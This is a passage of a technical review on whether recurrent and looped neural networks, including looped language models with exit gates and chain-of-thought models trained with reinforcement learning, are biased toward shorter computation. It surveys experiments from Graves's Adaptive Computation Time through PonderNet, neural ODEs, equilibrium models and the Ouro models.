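In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer than anyone else to offering a network both algorithms. They trained looped transformers, mostly with a two-layer block, to output every intermediate product of a sequence of up to 32 shuffles. They varied the number of passes allowed for a sequence of length n and scored only the output of the last pass. They also decoded the output after each pass to see which positions the network had already solved.

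The solved part of the sequence grew from left to right at a steady speed, and that speed was close to the slowest that would finish in time:

| Passes allowed | Positions per pass needed to finish | Shuffles of four objects | Even shuffles of five objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 | about 2.5 |

Interventions on the activations confirmed that the networks computed their answers this way. A disturbance damaged only later positions, and disturbing earlier positions did not affect those that were already solved. Some of the step-by-step solutions also worked on longer sequences. On parity with n passes, two of four runs trained on strings of up to 32 bits got at least 96% of 128-bit strings entirely right, though every run failed at 256 bits.

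With 2n passes, the network took about 64 passes over 32 shuffles that a scan could handle in five levels. This could reflect a bias towards slower algorithms, or training may have been unable to find the scan. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with only ⌈log2 n⌉ + 3 passes, which is eight for 32 shuffles. That is enough for a scan, at one level per pass, to solve the task. The networks instead kept moving from left to right at about two positions per pass, and got only 69% of positions right on 32 shuffles of four objects. When given 16 passes after training, they got 97% right. Training failed to find the scan even when it would have lowered the loss, so the scan's absence with 2n passes is weak evidence that training prefers the slower algorithm.

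One reason may be that looping puts the scan at a disadvantage. The step-by-step algorithm does the same thing in every pass, but a scan has to reach back twice as far each time, so a shared block has to track which pass it is on. In most experiments the networks also had no information about position, though adding it didn't change which algorithm they learned.

The different speeds are better evidence, because training could reach all of them with the same small architecture on shuffles of four objects. When the networks had more passes than they needed, training found a slow solution. Zhang and colleagues also started four networks from a fast solution, at 2.4 positions per pass, and continued training them with n passes. All four slowed to about 1.2 positions per pass, whereas a bias toward speed should have kept them fast.

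But the fast solutions may not have fit as well as the slow ones. Networks trained on the short schedule got worse when they ran for too long, with accuracy on 32 shuffles falling from 97% after 16 passes to 85% after 32 passes. The solutions may have slowed down as further training corrected these errors. Zhang and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that there are faster solutions that are just as easy to train for the same number of passes.

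Parity was an exception, because the networks never slowed below about one position per pass, however many passes they had. Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining single bits is so easy that going slower wouldn't make the solution simpler. On this view, training favours the simplest block that finishes in time, and the slow speeds on harder tasks are a by-product. A bias towards small weights or easily found solutions could produce the same pattern.

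Zhang and colleagues conclude that weight sharing switches training from the scan to the step-by-step algorithm. Their evidence that networks without weight sharing learn the scan comes mainly from Liu and colleagues, whose networks had too few layers for the step-by-step algorithm. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained without weight sharing had 12 layers for sequences of up to 32 positions, so they also couldn't have processed the longest sequences at one position per layer. Weight sharing may well cause the switch, but this hasn't been tested in networks with enough layers for either algorithm.

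No study has yet compared the two algorithms in a network where they differ only in speed. Giving the network enough layers for the slow algorithm wouldn't make the comparison fair, because in an untied network the slow algorithm needs more weights than a tree, and in a looped network the scan needs extra machinery to change its reach. The only evidence on speed alone comes from looped networks that had more time than they needed, and they mostly used the extra time.

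## Do recurrent networks that can stop early do so unprompted?

The looped networks that Zhang and colleagues trained had no way to stop early, but other recurrent networks can. Some have a halting unit that learns when to end the computation, and others use a numerical solver that repeats a learned layer until the answer is accurate enough. In both cases the running time depends on the weights, so a speed bias could favor weights that make the network stop sooner.

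Speed is also less ambiguous in these networks. The steps run one after another, and each applies the same block once, so a solution with fewer steps has lower serial depth and uses less total computation.

### Adaptive Computation Time

An ordinary recurrent network updates its state once for each input it reads. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the network update its state several times before moving on, with the same weights each time. After update n, a halting unit (an exit gate, in some looped language models) computes a number between 0 and 1 from the state s_n:

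h_n = σ(W·s_n + b)

Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, W is a set of weights and b is an offset. The network stops once the values h_1, h_2, … add up to at least 0.99. If it stops after N updates, the remainder is

R = 1 − (h_1 + … + h_(N−1))

The final output is an average of the outputs after each update, weighted by h_1, …, h_(N−1) and R, which add up to 1. The network averages its states in the same way before it reads the next input.

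Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The running total is 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.3, so the network stops after four updates. The remainder is 0.2, and the four outputs get weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2.

To limit the number of steps, Graves added a ponder cost to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + τ(N + R), summed over the inputs

The coefficient τ sets how heavily training penalizes computation time. Gradient descent can't reduce N directly, because N is a whole number and changes only in jumps, but it can reduce R by raising the earlier halting values. If h_3 in the example rises from 0.4 to 0.59, the running total reaches 0.99 after three updates and the network no longer runs the fourth.

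Graves's gradient formula shows what would happen without the ponder cost. If no further input follows, the gradient of the total loss with respect to an earlier halting value h_n is

(gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the output) · (y_n − y_N) − τ

where y_n is the output after update n and y_N is the output after the last one. With τ = 0, training lowers h_n if shifting weight toward the last output reduces the loss, and this tends to lengthen the computation. It raises h_n if shifting weight toward the earlier output reduces the loss. If the two outputs are the same, the gradient is zero. So apart from τ, the formula contains no direct pressure toward stopping early when an early answer is exactly as good as a late one. A speed bias would have to come from somewhere else, such as the way training changes the shared weights.

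### Do networks run for as long as they can?

Graves claims that without a constraint, a network "will naturally tend to 'ponder' each input for as long as possible", because doing so lets it avoid making predictions and incurring errors. Taken literally, this reason holds only if the network can postpone its answer forever. With a cap on the number of steps, the network has to answer eventually, and the loss scores that answer no matter when it comes.

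A better reason may be that a network's later outputs are often better than its earlier ones while it is still learning to use its steps, so training shifts weight toward the later ones. This effect fades once the outputs are right, because the gradient of the prediction loss is then close to zero. If this is the main cause, an unpenalized network should run for more steps as it learns, then level off below the cap.

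Graves's experiments don't test his claim directly, because he never set τ to zero. For the synthetic tasks, he tried values from 0.0001 upward and trained 20 networks for each. At the smallest value, running for 100 steps instead of 10 adds 0.009 to the loss. That is small compared with the 0.69 loss from guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question, but about equal to the prediction loss of a network that gives the right answer a probability of 99.1%. Graves also trained with Adam, which scales each parameter's updates by the recent size of its gradients, so even a tiny but steady penalty can determine which way the halting values move once the prediction gradients have faded.

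The starting weights also favoured stopping, because Graves initialised the halting unit's offset b to 1 to prevent very long computations early in training. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, a network whose state initially has little influence on the halting unit will stop after two updates. This gave fast solutions an initial advantage that does not reflect a preference for speed.

In every experiment, the networks learned to use far fewer steps than the cap allowed. The cap was 100 in most experiments, but Graves lowered it to 20 for addition because some networks ran for very long early in training. The penalties used may be why the networks stopped early, but so may the starting offset or the way the pressure to continue fades.

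His language experiment also counts somewhat against the idea that networks keep computing to avoid errors. A network that predicted Wikipedia text one character at a time took extra steps at spaces and full stops, where they might help it predict the next word or sentence. It took no extra steps on random ID numbers, where errors are unavoidable and more computation can't help. But this network was trained with a τ of 0.006, so extra steps would have increased its loss.

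### Fast and slow solutions to the same task

Graves's parity task is a variant of the 64-bit example. Between 1 and 64 of the input's 64 positions hold +1 or −1, the rest hold 0, and the network has to determine whether the number of +1s is odd. The network has a single hidden layer of 128 units and receives the whole input at every step. Networks that couldn't take extra steps had an average error rate of almost 40%, compared with less than 5% for those that could and had a τ of 0.03 or less.

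Networks with a low τ varied widely in how many steps they took, and Graves concludes that training can find many correct solutions with very different running times. Some networks with the lowest values of τ needed far more steps once the input had more than about 32 non-zero positions, which he takes as a sign of an inefficient algorithm. He speculates that a higher τ makes networks process larger chunks of the input at each step. For a 64-bit input, a network that handles one bit per step needs about 64 steps, while one that handles eight bits per step needs about eight.

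These runs clustered neither at the fast end nor near the cap. A strong speed bias should have made them all fast, especially since the starting offset and the small penalty also favored speed. If networks ran for as long as possible, the runs should have ended up near the cap. The spread fits ease of discovery better, on which each run keeps whichever algorithm its random starting weights led to.

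This doesn't rule out a weak speed bias, however. Nobody knows how running times are distributed among the settings of the weights that solve the task. If nearly all of those settings took close to 100 steps, a wide spread of running times well below 100 would still be a shift toward speed. The runs also differed in accuracy, so some of the slower networks may have fitted the data better.

Addition allows a fairer comparison, because networks solved it perfectly at every value of τ. They had to keep a running total of up to five numbers with up to five digits each. The most efficient networks had the highest τ and used about one extra step per digit, as an efficient method of long addition should. They also learned from fewer examples, so the fast method was apparently not harder to find. If training strongly favoured speed on its own, networks with a low τ should have found the fast method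 too.

With low penalties, running times also varied widely on a task in which networks applied a chain of up to ten logic gates, even though the error rate was close to zero. Some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate. Graves suspects they had learned one method for short chains and another for long ones.

### Avoiding the penalty without saving time

The ponder cost charges for the steps a network actually takes. Graves also tried charging for the expected number of steps, which seems more natural if one reads h_n as the probability of stopping at step n. The probability that the network gets to step n and stops there is then

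p_n = h_n · (1 − h_1) · … · (1 − h_(n−1))

and the expected number of steps is the sum of n · p_n. Networks trained with this charge learned to keep it low while still running for a long time.

For example, a network can set h_1 to 0.98, just below the threshold, keep the next eight values at 0 and set the tenth to 1. It runs for ten steps, but the probabilities are 0.98 for the first and 0.02 for the tenth, so the expected number of steps is only 1.18. The tenth output has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, but if the network makes it 500 times as large as the first, it contributes about ten times as much. Graves found this pattern in trained networks, which made their late states and outputs much larger than their early ones.

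These networks would seem fast if judged only by their expected number of steps. Evidence for a speed bias therefore has to come from the number of steps a network actually runs, not from a learned estimate of it. The trick also needs large outputs, which usually require large weights, so weight decay might have discouraged it.

### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, made halting fully probabilistic. After each step n, the network gives a prediction and a probability λ_n of stopping now if it hasn't stopped before. The overall probability of stopping at step n is

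p_n = λ_n · (1 − λ_1) · … · (1 − λ_(n−1))

In use, the network draws a random number after each step to decide whether to stop, and its answer is the prediction it made at the step where it stops. In training, the loss is

Σ p_n · (loss of the prediction at step n) + β · KL(p ‖ prior)

The loss scores each step's prediction separately, so making a late output larger no longer gives it more influence. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the halting probabilities are from a fixed geometric prior. This prior gives step n a probability proportional to (1 − λ_p)^(n−1), so each step is less likely than the one before by a constant factor. Without a limit on the number of steps, the prior's mean is 1/λ_p.

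Banino and colleagues write that they don't explicitly minimise the number of steps and that pressure toward efficiency arises naturally "as a form of Occam's razor". But the prior supplies a good deal of it. If one writes out the divergence, it equals

(expected steps − 1) · ln(1/(1 − λ_p)) − (entropy of p) + constant

where the entropy is larger the more evenly the network spreads its stopping over many steps. The first term is a ponder cost. On parity, β was 0.01, so a λ_p of 0.1 charges about 0.001 per expected step, ten times Graves's smallest τ. A λ_p of 0.9 charges about 0.023. The entropy term pulls the other way, and the two balance when the halting probabilities match the prior.

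One of their parity results still looks like an unprompted preference for speed. With λ_p at 0.1, the prior has a mean of 10 steps, but over 30 runs the networks settled at roughly three. If every step's prediction were equally good, the loss would be lowest when the network matched the prior, so something other than the prior made these networks stop sooner.

At least two explanations don't involve a speed bias. First, the networks may never have been near 10 steps. If the halting unit starts with small weights and no offset, λ_n starts at about 0.5, which gives a mean of two steps. With such a small β, the prior may have been too weak to move them further. The 20-step limit also lowers the prior's mean to about seven, if one rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Second, later predictions may have been worse. Matching the prior requires good answers at every step up to the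 limit, and Zhang and colleagues found that looped networks can lose accuracy when they run for longer than they need. Stopping after three steps would then fit the data better.

When Banino and colleagues trained PonderNet on parity inputs with up to 48 non-zero positions and tested it on inputs with 49 to 96, its average number of steps rose to five and its accuracy was almost perfect. It could therefore take extra steps when the task required them. Networks with Adaptive Computation Time did no better than chance on the same test. The only prior that prevented PonderNet from learning parity was the one with λ_p = 0.9, which has a mean of about one step.

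On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks, a transformer with PonderNet took 1,658 steps to solve all 20, compared with 10,161 for a similar transformer with Graves's method. Both were trained with a loss that encouraged stopping, so the difference is between two ways of penalizing computation time.

Banino and colleagues also trained networks on parity using Graves's method without a penalty, which Graves didn't try in his own experiments. They capped the networks at 20 steps. They wanted to find out how sensitive the method's performance is to τ, and they don't report how many steps these networks took.

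### Networks whose running time depends on a solver

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, replaced the layer-by-layer updates of a residual network with continuous movement:

dh/dt = f(h, t)

Here h is the state and f is a small learned network that gives the direction and speed at which the state moves. To find the final state, a numerical solver evaluates f at a series of moments, spaced so that the estimated error stays within a set tolerance. A few evaluations are enough if the state moves in a straight line at constant speed, but a sharply bending path takes many more. Each evaluation is like running one layer, and all of them use the same weights.

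The ordinary training loss doesn't penalize evaluations, so these models show how running time changes when training doesn't reward speed. Chen and colleagues found that the number of evaluations increased throughout training, which they presumed was because the model was becoming more complex. A correction added in 2026 changed their count for the backward pass, which computes gradients, but didn't affect this result.

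*FFJORD* (Grathwohl, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used the same idea to turn random noise into realistic data. The number of evaluations tended to grow during training and could become "prohibitively large". In one set of models with different numbers of dimensions, the number rose and then levelled off at the same value for every model. Grathwohl and colleagues attribute this value to the difficulty of the transformation. For example, if the data already have the same distribution as the noise, the best solution is to leave the noise unchanged.

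The increase therefore often accompanies a better fit, so it isn't clear evidence against a speed bias. *Augmented Neural ODEs* (Dupont, Doucet and Teh, 2019) shows how fitting the data can require more evaluations. Two paths of a neural ODE can never cross, so if one class of points lies inside a ring formed by another, the model can separate them only by squeezing the inner points through gaps between the training examples in the ring, which takes many evaluations. On a one-dimensional version of the task, the number of evaluations nearly doubled during training. It hardly increased when Dupont and colleagues gave the state extra dimensions, which let the inner points move out of the plane.

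Extra dimensions also helped on photographs. The ordinary model needed about 100 evaluations to reach the same loss on CIFAR-10 that the augmented one reached with about 50. The augmented models had more parameters in this comparison, but they also reached lower losses with fewer evaluations when Dupont and colleagues equalized the parameter counts. Some ordinary models that overfitted handwritten digits became unstable during training and needed more than 1,000 evaluations.

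Better evidence comes from experiments that penalize complicated paths in the same kind of model. *Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve* (2020) makes the path smoother by penalizing its higher derivatives. In three applications, the fit generally became substantially worse only after the penalty had cut the number of evaluations the solver needed by about half. So there were solutions that fitted the data almost as well with about half as many evaluations, but training did not reach them without the penalty.

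### Equilibrium models

A deep equilibrium model repeats one layer f until its output no longer changes. The result is a state z* that satisfies

z* = f(z*, x)

for the input x. A solver looks for this state and stops when the remaining change is small enough or when it reaches a limit on the number of evaluations. According to Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, the solver can need more than three times as many iterations at the end of training as at the beginning. They describe this as a tendency to learn "deeper" networks and find it unsurprising that training without a penalty keeps going in this direction.

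If the solver reaches the equilibrium z*, the loss depends only on z* and not on how long the solver took to find it. Suppose one layer outputs z* immediately from any starting state, and a second layer outputs the average of z* and the current state. Both layers have the same equilibrium, but applying the second one repeatedly only halves the distance to z* each time, so it takes ten repetitions to reduce that distance a thousandfold. A speed bias would favour the first layer, but the loss is the same for both.

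Bai and colleagues came close to this comparison when they trained a model with 200 parameters to fit a curve through about 4,000 points, with and without a penalty on the Jacobian, which describes how strongly the layer's output depends on its current state. All versions learned almost the same function and fitted the curve closely. The penalized models reached their equilibrium much faster, while the unpenalized one zigzagged toward it. Without the penalty, then, training ended at a slow solution even though a much faster one computed nearly the same function. The experiment used a tiny model and one invented task, but it held the fit almost constant, which most of the other experiments don't.

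The penalty also reduced the number of evaluations in large models, with a slight loss of performance:

| Task | No penalty | No penalty, stopped early | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting Wikipedia text (perplexity, lower is better) | 24.0 with 30 evaluations | 29.2 with 12 | 24.9 with 12 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (accuracy) | 93.6% with 17 | 89.1% with 6 | 93.1% with 6 |
| ImageNet photographs, smaller model (accuracy) | 75.4% with 27 | not reported | 74.5% with 14 |

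Stopping the unpenalized models early hurt their performance much more than training with the penalty did, so they relied on the extra evaluations even though other models could do nearly as well without them. These results are on new data, so they don't show how well each model fitted its training set. But Bai and colleagues mention that the training loss on CIFAR-10 usually falls almost to zero, so being slow probably couldn't have improved the fit much there.

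Some slowness is unavoidable when a layer combines information only from nearby pixels. If it uses a 5-by-5 patch of an image, each repetition extends its reach by two pixels in every direction, so six repetitions cover only 12 pixels each way. Bai and colleagues give this as the reason the penalty saved less on ImageNet, whose images are larger.

Weight decay affects continuous and equilibrium models differently. Grathwohl and colleagues found that it reduced the number of evaluations in their continuous models but slightly worsened performance. Dupont and colleagues got the fewest evaluations by combining it with extra dimensions. So small weights can go with less computation even when all the steps share the same weights, probably because f changes more gently and the solver can take larger steps. In equilibrium models, Bai and colleagues found weight decay generally ineffective and sometimes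 harmful. In one language model, a coefficient of only one millionth failed to stabilise the solver, and the model began to diverge after 50,000 training steps. Many of these models rescale their activations inside the layer, so smaller weights don't necessarily make the layer's output less sensitive to its current state.

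## What do language models do when they can choose how long to compute?

A language model can compute for longer by writing more tokens before it gives its answer or, if it is looped, by repeating its block more times before it produces the next token. A speed bias could show up in either case, but it is hard to detect because later steps often improve the predictions, and because most training objectives for these models also influence the number of steps, sometimes in unintended ways.

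### Ouro's exit gate

The best-known looped language models are the Ouro models, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. One has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and the other has 2.6 billion in 48. Each can run its whole stack of layers up to four times per token. After each loop, an exit gate computes the probability of stopping there. As in PonderNet, these values determine the overall probability p_t of exiting at loop t, and the last loop gets whatever probability is left. The training loss for each token is

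Σ p_t · ℓ_t − β · H(p)

Here ℓ_t is the prediction loss after loop t, and H(p) = −Σ p_t ln p_t is the entropy of the exit probabilities, which is highest when all loops are equally likely.

PonderNet's geometric prior penalizes longer computation. Zhu and colleagues wanted exits to depend on the difficulty of the input rather than on a general preference for more or less computation, so they chose a uniform prior, which gives every exit step the same probability. Penalizing distance from this prior is equivalent, up to a constant, to rewarding the entropy of the exit distribution.

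A gate with no speed bias should make p_t proportional to e^(−ℓ_t/β), because this minimizes the total in the formula when the prediction losses are fixed. If β is 0.05 and the losses after the four loops are 2.60, 2.50, 2.48 and 2.48, the best exit probabilities are about 3%, 24%, 36% and 36%. The last two loops get the same probability because they fit equally well, even though the fourth takes longer. A speed bias would have to appear as extra probability on the third loop.

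Zhu and colleagues argue that without the entropy term, the gate would end up always using the maximum number of loops. Up to some depth, later loops usually have a lower loss, so gradient descent shifts probability toward them. Each loop's loss is weighted by p_t, so the loops that gain probability also get more of the training signal, which improves them further and raises their probability again. This process doesn't require a preference for long computations.

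The entropy term counteracts this process and can shorten the computation even though the prior is uniform. If all four loops were equally good, the gate would stop after 2.5 loops on average. So when an Ouro model stops before the fourth loop, its training objective has encouraged it to do so.

A second stage of training discourages extra loops more directly. Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate, using labels that favour another loop if the last one reduced the loss by more than 0.005. The pressure to stop is mild. With their settings, the label gives a 99% probability of continuing if the last loop reduced the loss by 0.1, and still gives 44% if it didn't reduce the loss at all.

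### Gates that collapse to the first loop

Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite problem in *Closing the Loop*, where they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model of the same design with a simpler procedure. Early in training, the gate put nearly all of its probability on the first loop. The later loops stopped receiving gradient, and the model continued to train as an ordinary transformer.

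Whether the gate recovered depended on β and the learning rate. When training started at the full learning rate, the gate collapsed at both β = 0.05 and β = 0.15. At 0.15 it recovered within about 1,000 steps, but at 0.05 it was still collapsed when the run ended at step 2,267. When Marchenko and colleagues instead raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps, the gate never came close to collapsing at 0.15, and at 0.05 it recovered by about step 1,500.

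A speed bias that only chooses among equally good solutions can't explain the collapsed runs. Their prediction loss looked the same as that of the other runs at the time, but their total loss was different because the objective also rewards entropy in the gate. A collapsed gate has an entropy of almost zero, while an even spread over four loops has an entropy of ln 4. Collapse therefore reduces the entropy reward by as much as 0.07 with β at 0.05, and by as much as 0.21 with β at 0.15. A run with the same prediction loss and a more even gate would fit the objective better.

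The collapsed solution was also worse in the long run. A collapsed model is effectively an ordinary transformer, and an ordinary transformer of the same size as the looped model eventually solved 69% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 83% for the looped model with four loops.

The first loop may have an early advantage because of how the gate computes its probabilities. If the gate starts with a 50% chance of stopping after each loop, the four exit probabilities are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. The first loop then gets half of the training signal, and its gradient passes through fewer layers. Large early updates could make the gate collapse onto the first loop before the later loops have learned anything useful. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the finding that gradually increasing the learning rate helps.

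The same feedback can also eliminate a loop in the middle. When Marchenko and colleagues converted the pretrained model Qwen3-1.7B into one with three loops, the gate in one run stopped using the second loop, whose loss rose to about 10, as bad as guessing among 22,000 equally likely tokens. The gate kept the first and third loops, so neither a preference for short computations nor a preference for long ones would explain the result. Guaranteeing every loop at least 1.67% of the training signal kept the second loop's loss low. All of this points to ease of discovery, because loops that fall behind early get less training and can't catch up.

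An eight-loop run by the same group is a better test of speed bias, because several of its loops fit about equally well. The loss stopped improving after the third or fourth loop, and loops five to eight each changed it by about 0.01 or less. The gate spread its probability evenly over loops four to eight. With β at 0.1, this is close to what the formula predicts for a gate with no bias toward fewer or more loops.

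The result counts against a strong preference for early exits but not against a very weak one. If training had in effect penalized each extra loop by 0.05, the eighth loop should have had only 14% of the fourth loop's probability. With a penalty of 0.001 per loop, it would have had 96%, and the difference would be hard to notice.

The same model stopped improving after half of the available loops. The training loss could explain this without a speed bias in the block itself. It scores the prediction after every loop, so a block that predicts well by the third loop gets a lower loss than one that needs all eight.

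### Predicted loops and actual loops

A gate's average exit can be misleading about how much a model computes. For *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a maximum of eight loops. Some of these models made each prediction from a weighted mixture of the states after all eight loops. Their gates gave an average exit of 3.6 to 3.8 loops. But tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9 loops on average under a common rule that stops a token once its exit probabilities add up to 90%. For example, a token with an 18% probability of exiting at the eighth loop has to run all eight, because the probabilities for the first seven add up to only 82%, even if its average exit is 3.7.

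Stopping these tokens earlier made the predictions much worse, because the training loss had never scored the state after a single loop. Wu and colleagues therefore trained other models whose loss scored every loop separately, as in PonderNet and Ouro. They used a geometric prior on the number of loops, with a mean of about three, and varied the prior's weight β.

With β at 0.01, the prior adds a penalty of only about 0.003 per expected loop. In one model with 140 million parameters, the predicted number of loops rose from 3.0 to 5.6 during the first 9,000 training steps, well past the prior's mean. In PonderNet's parity networks, the number of computation steps settled below the mean of their prior. The prior was weak in both cases, so the number of computation steps probably depended mostly on which steps gave better predictions and how the gate was initialized.

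A stronger prior changed how much the early loops contributed to the models' predictions. The table shows the prediction error, in bits per byte on held-out text, for models with 370 million parameters that had to stop after a given number of loops.

| Training | 1 loop | 3 loops | 5 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every loop scored, weak prior (β = 0.01) | 1.430 | 1.251 | 1.182 | 1.092 |
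| Every loop scored, strong prior (β = 0.1) | 1.158 | 1.094 | 1.088 | 1.087 |
| No gate, random number of loops | 1.221 | 1.108 | 1.091 | 1.088 |

After five loops, the model with the strong prior predicted text about as well as the model with the weak prior did after eight. So a faster solution of similar quality existed, but training didn't find it when the penalty on time was weak. The equilibrium models of Bai and colleagues similarly became much faster under a penalty, with little loss of accuracy.

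The last row suggests that models need training at different numbers of loops, rather than a penalty on computation time, to do well with fewer loops. These models had no gate and no prior. Wu and colleagues trained them with a random number of loops each time, eight on average, and the models too did nearly as well after five loops as after eight. With a weak prior, by contrast, the gate's probabilities set the weight of each loop's loss, so training mainly improved the loops to which the gate already gave high probability.

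Wu and colleagues also trained models of 140 million parameters with Adaptive Computation Time and varied the ponder cost. At 0.0001, the smallest value Graves used, the models ran an average of 7.99 of the eight loops per token. At 0.01, they still ran about 7.4 with a strict stopping rule. At 0.1 and above, nearly every stopping rule ended the computation after one loop.

Most of this change follows from how much each loop lowers the loss. The models that stopped after one loop were about 0.05 bits per byte worse than those that ran for nearly eight. If a token has about four bytes, the seven extra loops lower the loss by roughly 0.14 nats per token, or 0.02 per loop. This is far more than a penalty of 0.0001 per loop and far less than a penalty of 0.1, so a speed bias isn't needed to explain why the models switched from long computations to short ones somewhere in between.

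### What the gates respond to

The models with 140 million parameters and a strong prior used more loops on harder tokens, averaging 2.3 for the easiest fifth and 3.5 for the hardest fifth. But tokens of medium difficulty gained more from looping than the hardest ones did. Going from one loop to eight lowered their loss by 0.34, compared with 0.12 for the hardest tokens. The gates seem to respond more to how uncertain a prediction is than to how much further computation would improve it.

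Ouro's gate is better timed. Wu and colleagues grouped the 2.6-billion-parameter model's tokens by the loop at which the gate stopped them. For tokens that took more than one loop, the last loop lowered the loss by 1.1 to 1.7 on average, while the next one would have lowered it by less than 0.05. But Zhu and colleagues had trained the gate on this kind of measured improvement, so its good timing doesn't show that the model would tend to save steps without that training.

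Simple rules can often replace such a gate. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained small models with up to six loops to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23. Some models learned a gate, while others used a fixed weighting of the losses after each loop that favoured the early loops. After training, Popescu and colleagues gave the models without a gate a rule that stopped the computation once the leading answer was far enough ahead of the runner-up.

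The models with fixed weights reached 99% accuracy with about 1.6 loops on average. Comparable models with a simple linear gate needed 2.8 loops to reach 95% and never reached 98%. To test whether the gate itself caused the gap, Popescu and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked well on the models with fixed weights but did not improve those originally trained jointly with a gate. Joint training had apparently produced poor intermediate predictions that no later stopping rule could fix.

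The fixed weights also affected how fast the solutions were. With equal weights on all six loops, the models needed about 2.2 loops to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1.4 when the early loops had larger weights. Neither version penalizes running time, but the second rewards correct early predictions more, so its faster solutions come from the objective.

The comparison between gates and simple rules is less clear on Ouro. Popescu and colleagues compared them on six question-answering tests with both model sizes. The best simple rule beat the gate on accuracy in five of the twelve cases, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three.

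Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, found that which stopping method saves more computation can depend on how the stopping thresholds are set. He trained a small classifier to predict when the answer of the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model would no longer change, and compared it with the model's own gate on 8,517 questions. He set the thresholds so that each method lost at most one percentage point of accuracy on the development data. The classifier saved 5.3 percentage points more of the loops than the gate when the upper confidence bound of the accuracy loss also had to stay within that limit, but the gate saved 2.2 points more when only the measured loss had to. The classifier had no demonstrable advantage over an untrained rule that stops when two successive loops give nearly the same answer probabilities.

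### Exits that leave the computation running

Pagadala also points out that Ouro's released code runs all four loops for every token. The gate only selects which loop's prediction to use, so an early exit saves no computation in that code. Studies that count the later loops as saved computation are estimating what a different implementation could save.

Skipping those loops can do harm, because later tokens may depend on them. *CHASE* (Yu, Matsuo and colleagues, 2026) added an Ouro-style gate to looped versions of Mamba, a language model that carries a running memory from token to token. When a token actually skipped its remaining loops, it no longer updated the memory that those loops keep for later tokens, and prediction quality collapsed. After further training with such gaps, the models could skip about half of the loops and stay close to their original quality.

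Transformers have a milder form of this problem. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with 370-million-parameter models, the models with a gate did slightly better than those without one. Hiding the states that a stopped token would have computed in later loops made the gated models do worse than the others. Reusing the token's last computed states restored most of the advantage. So a model may still use the computation that follows an early exit, even if it doesn't need it for the current token.

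Serving many users at once reduces the savings further. If a computer generates 32 texts together, each step takes as long as the slowest token in the batch. In the 370-million-parameter models with a strong prior, tokens stopped after 2.8 loops on average, but batches ran for 4.4. An inductive bias that shortened the average token's computation might save little time in practice.

### Early stops without a charge for time

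Of the studies in this group, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing a network limit its computation without being explicitly rewarded for it. The network is a three-layer block, repeated up to 20 times, trained on tasks such as adding binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits. For each example, it draws a stopping point at random from its learned exit probabilities, and training scores only the prediction at that point. The stopping unit gets a higher reward when the prediction loss is lower, plus a small bonus for entropy, and there is no penalty for extra steps.

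On short additions, the trained networks still gave substantial probability to stopping after few loops, and the probability shifted toward more loops as the inputs got longer. A speed bias would explain this, but so would the stopping unit's initial state. If the unit starts with a 50% chance of stopping after each loop, as PonderNet's may have done, the network rarely samples the later loops, so training mostly improves the early ones. The unit learns to stop later only if later loops predict better, which they may not on short additions. For the same reason, a unit that initially favoured late stops might have continued to favour them.

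Zhu and colleagues report a similar puzzle. They trained an Ouro model with reinforcement learning in which it always ran four loops, but afterwards it still used fewer when that was beneficial. They don't know why. The gate may have kept what it learned earlier, when its training rewarded early exits.

Marchenko and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments show how easily such results can arise by accident. When they let the reward signal adjust the exit probabilities of a larger model, the gate collapsed onto earlier loops. They regard this as the same kind of failure as the collapse early in pretraining.

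### Longer answers under reinforcement learning

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, also gives the model more time to compute. A longer chain increases both serial depth and total work. Pretraining provides little evidence about whether models tend toward short chains, because they learn to imitate texts whose length people chose. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and often gets a reward only for the final result, so it can arrive at its own chain length.

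*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company DeepSeek-AI trained it from a pretrained model by rewarding correct answers and adherence to a required format, with no explicit reward or penalty for length. During training, the average answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

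This growth rules out a speed bias strong enough to outweigh a large gain in accuracy. It is little evidence for or against a weaker bias, because the longer answers came with much better results.

The training algorithm also affected length in a way that had nothing to do with accuracy. DeepSeek used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards. An answer with a reward above the group's average gets a positive advantage A, and one below the average gets a negative advantage. Training then makes the tokens of good answers more likely and those of bad answers less likely. In the original version, the strength of this push on each token is proportional to

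A / (number of tokens in the answer)

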